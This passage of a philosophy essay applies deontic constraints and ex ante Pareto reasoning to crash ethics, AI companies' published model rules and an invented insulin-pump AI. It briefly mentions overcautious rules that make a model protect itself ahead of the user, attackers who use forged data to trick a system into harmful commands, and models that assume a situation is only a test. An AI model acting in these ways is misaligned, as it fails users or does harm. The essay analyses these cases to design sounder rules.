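Hitting the wall halves the number of deaths in each crash, but it quadruples the risk for someone who mostly drives alone. The commission's condition therefore fails as long as some people know they mostly drive alone. A legislature could treat everyone as having average risks, but that would ignore what solitary drivers know about their own lives.

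The commission's other rules would also exclude this program, since the passenger has no duty to die for the pedestrians. They would presumably exclude swerving onto the sidewalk too, because people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who take no part in them. That leaves crashes in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can only affect how many of them die. The commission found it reasonable to demand the fewest deaths in these crashes, but its members could not reach a consensus. The Pareto argument is also most useful here, since the difference in size may be nearly the only thing that makes a person more likely to be in one group than the other.

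### Published rules for AI models

A car in an unavoidable crash has no harmless option, but a language model can nearly always decline a request. This makes it easier to give a model absolute rules about its own acts, because it can follow all of them at once by declining. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they also list some hard constraints, which Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes as high-stakes behaviors that Claude should never engage in.

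Hard constraints described this way resemble deontic constraints. They restrict the model's own actions, so a model should not break one even to prevent three copies of itself from breaking it.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to keep to these constraints even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. A model persuaded by the argument for pushing a suitcase would still have to refuse if a hard constraint covered the case. Their reasons for such rules are mostly practical. Clear rules make sense when mistakes would be very serious, when a model's own judgment may not be sound enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate it.

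They also see a danger in rules that a model follows even when doing so helps no one. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this is not in the person's interest. A model trained on this rule might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". This is the old complaint that constraints direct an agent's concern toward itself, made here as a testable prediction about training.

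OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is now organized around five values. One is minimizing harm, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's acts. These two requirements conflict whenever crossing a boundary would lead to less harm, as it would for the agent on the footbridge.

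In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls OpenAI's five values "deontological principles and rules of action" and contrasts them with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The two approaches do differ, but Anthropic's hard constraints are at least as deontological as anything he describes in OpenAI's guidance.

Two of OpenAI's additions bear on the suitcase cases. Mowshowitz reports a new note that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. An ex-ante deontologist who expects to refuse at 13:00 can lock a motor onto the lever at noon, but a model that follows this note could not do this if the push itself were prohibited. Under the revised Spec, models should also not treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". They therefore should not substitute hypothetical consent for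 actual consent, which the German court also refused to do for the passengers.

When a model that cannot tell its users apart answers a common question, it is in effect choosing a policy. Suppose 10,000 people ask how to get into a locked phone, and ten of them have stolen the phone they ask about. Answering is good for everyone who asks but bad for the ten owners, so ex ante Pareto doesn't settle what the model should do. One could instead assess people's prospects at an earlier time, when anyone might later forget a passcode or have a phone stolen. But as with the redirected wartime bombs, that requires a rule about which earlier advantages count.

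### A million insulin pumps

In this invented example, an AI system manages the insulin pumps of a million patients. Overnight, a software fault will give each patient a 3-in-10,000 chance of an overdose that causes permanent injury. The system can prevent this with a repair that works only if every pump installs it. But the repair will make exactly 100 pumps deliver the same overdose, and each patient is equally likely to have one of them. The system has a rule against sending a command that will injure a patient.

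Without the repair, about 300 patients will suffer the injury. The repair reduces that number to 100 and each patient's risk to 1 in 10,000, but the system will have inflicted those 100 injuries itself. On average, only 0.03 of those 100 patients would have suffered an overdose from the fault, so nearly all of them would have avoided injury if the system had done nothing.

Suppose first that nobody can find out which 100 pumps are affected until the repair is complete. Three ways of deciding are then available:

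- **A rule without exceptions.** The system does not send the repair, and about 300 patients are worse off for it. This choice is dominated in prospect, since the repair is better for every patient, but almost certainly not in outcome, because the 100 would be worse off with the repair.
- **An exception fixed in advance.** The designers let the system break the rule if this improves everyone's prospect when it starts, and then have it finish what it started. The system sends the repair, and its choice is not dominated.
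- **A fresh decision each time.** The system breaks the rule only if this improves everyone's prospect at the moment of acting. It also sends the repair.

Now suppose the repair takes an hour, and the system receives the names of the 100 patients halfway through. It can still cancel, but cancelling would give all one million patients an hour of nausea and leave the original fault in place.

| Way of deciding | What the system does | What happens | Dominated at the start? |
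|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | Never starts | About 300 injuries | In prospect, by finishing the repair |
| Exception fixed in advance | Starts and finishes | 100 injuries | No |
| Fresh decision, without planning ahead | Starts, then cancels | About 300 injuries, and nausea for everyone | In outcome, by never starting |
| Fresh decision, planning ahead | Never starts | About 300 injuries | In prospect, by finishing the repair |

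Once the names arrive, neither finishing nor stopping is dominated, because finishing raises the risk for the 100 named patients from 0.03% to certainty and lowers it to zero for everyone else. A system that decides afresh at this point therefore cancels, and if it has not planned for this, a million people feel sick for no benefit. A system that plans ahead, an approach called sophisticated choice, avoids the nausea by forgoing the repair.

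It can also go wrong in the same way as the early push. Suppose a faster repair finishes before the names arrive but gives every patient an hour of nausea. A system that predicts it would cancel the slower repair will choose the faster one, as long as the nausea is less than 1/5,000 as bad as the injury. The same 100 patients suffer an overdose either way, so the faster repair's outcome is dominated by the slower one's. Across a million patients, the unnecessary nausea could add up to almost as much harm as 200 permanent injuries.

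Only the exception fixed in advance avoids both kinds of domination here, and it does so by resolute choice. The drawback is that the system must keep to the plan even when someone it will harm objects. Ruth, one of the 100, may see a warning on her pump and call the clinic to beg the system to stop. Like A on the footbridge, she will care little that the plan was in her interest half an hour ago.

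The distant past is less of a problem for a machine than for the agent on the footbridge, because designers can write down an exception, publish it and say when it expires. A forgotten forecast from 1990 then can't make a killing permissible. This gives the exception a definite scope, as a law has. But it doesn't make Ruth a party to the exception, and if she never had a chance to refuse the pump or the exception, publication won't do much to answer her objection.

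The effects of the exceptionless rule also depend on its wording. If the repair worked on one pump at a time, a rule against sending any command that might injure a patient would deny Ruth a repair that cuts her risk by two-thirds and affects nobody else. Designers could allow treatments that help the patient who bears the risk, but a million such treatments together would almost certainly injure someone, which raises the problem of the three buttons again.

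### Trust and fallible judgment

*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* drew a different defense of rules when it appeared on the forum LessWrong in May 2026. One reader said the case for deontology comes from the benefits of committing to policies, which help people coordinate and trust each other, and from the limits of our reasoning, especially when we want to reach a certain conclusion. Another objected that nobody is ever in the position of these agents, who can't talk to anyone and know everything except who is in which suitcase. A third imagined a button that kills a stranger and gives a billion dollars to charity, and asked how anyone could come to believe that it did this.

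The essay's author replied to the first reader that following rules because doing so has good consequences is a kind of consequentialism that the author accepts. The author defines deontology as a view that sometimes forbids an act even if it is guaranteed to have better consequences, counting all indirect effects. Another reader answered the complaint about realism by suggesting that we ask what an ideal reasoner with our moral views would do in these cases.

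The insulin pumps show how strong the argument from fallible judgment can be. Suppose an attacker can send false data that makes a harmful command look like the repair, and that the command would injure all million patients. If a system that makes exceptions falls for this with probability *e*, it will cause about 100 + 999,900*e* injuries on average, compared with 300 for a system that never breaks the rule. The system that never breaks the rule therefore causes fewer injuries on average if *e* is more than about 1 in 5,000. Designers would need a lot of evidence to be sure that *e* was lower, particularly if people have something to gain from deceiving the system.

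In that case, the exceptionless rule also gives every patient the better prospect. The argument is therefore consistent with ex ante Pareto, which it applies to the designers' choice of a system. On this argument, a system that makes exceptions would not improve people's chances. I think the paper is too quick to call this consequentialism, because a contractualist could accept it too. The designers can tell each of the 300 injured patients that the rule was best for that patient on the evidence the designers had, without mentioning the total number of injuries.

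The argument from trust fits the author's description better. The repair prevents 200 injuries on average. But if news of it led 10,000 patients to give up their pumps, and each then faced an additional 2% risk of the same injury, the expected 200 extra injuries would cancel the benefit. A patient who was never going to give up the pump would still be safer with the exception, so this loss counts against the exception only if one adds up effects on different people. The argument would also no longer apply if nobody ever found out about the repair, yet most deontologists would not say that secrecy makes it right to injure Ruth.

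The reader's doubts about the button are especially relevant to AI models, because people can easily invent a story in which breaking a rule saves lives. A model has good reason to distrust such stories, but it would be dangerous for it to conclude that the whole situation must be a test and that nobody can get hurt. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when a task looks like part of a simulation or an evaluation. He thinks models should treat all effects this way, not only side effects. That seems right, since the injuries from a forged repair would be direct effects of the command.

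Regulators often know the risk to a whole population without knowing who will be harmed, as with vaccines. Reliable knowledge of what each option will do in an emergency is much rarer. In 2017, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving noted that no car yet had all the information it would need to compare the harms from different crashes. Better sensors and models may narrow this gap, and as they do, the argument that rules should have no exceptions because predictions can be wrong will weaken.

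Trust and fallible judgment can therefore justify building a system that refuses to send the repair, even though refusing will sometimes worsen everyone's prospects. But they do not explain why refusing would be right if the system and everyone who relied on it knew that the data were genuine and that nobody would give up a pump. A defender of the rule would then have to appeal to something else, such as Ruth's right not to be injured for the benefit of others, and explain why it should still count before anyone knows that she is the one who needs its protection.
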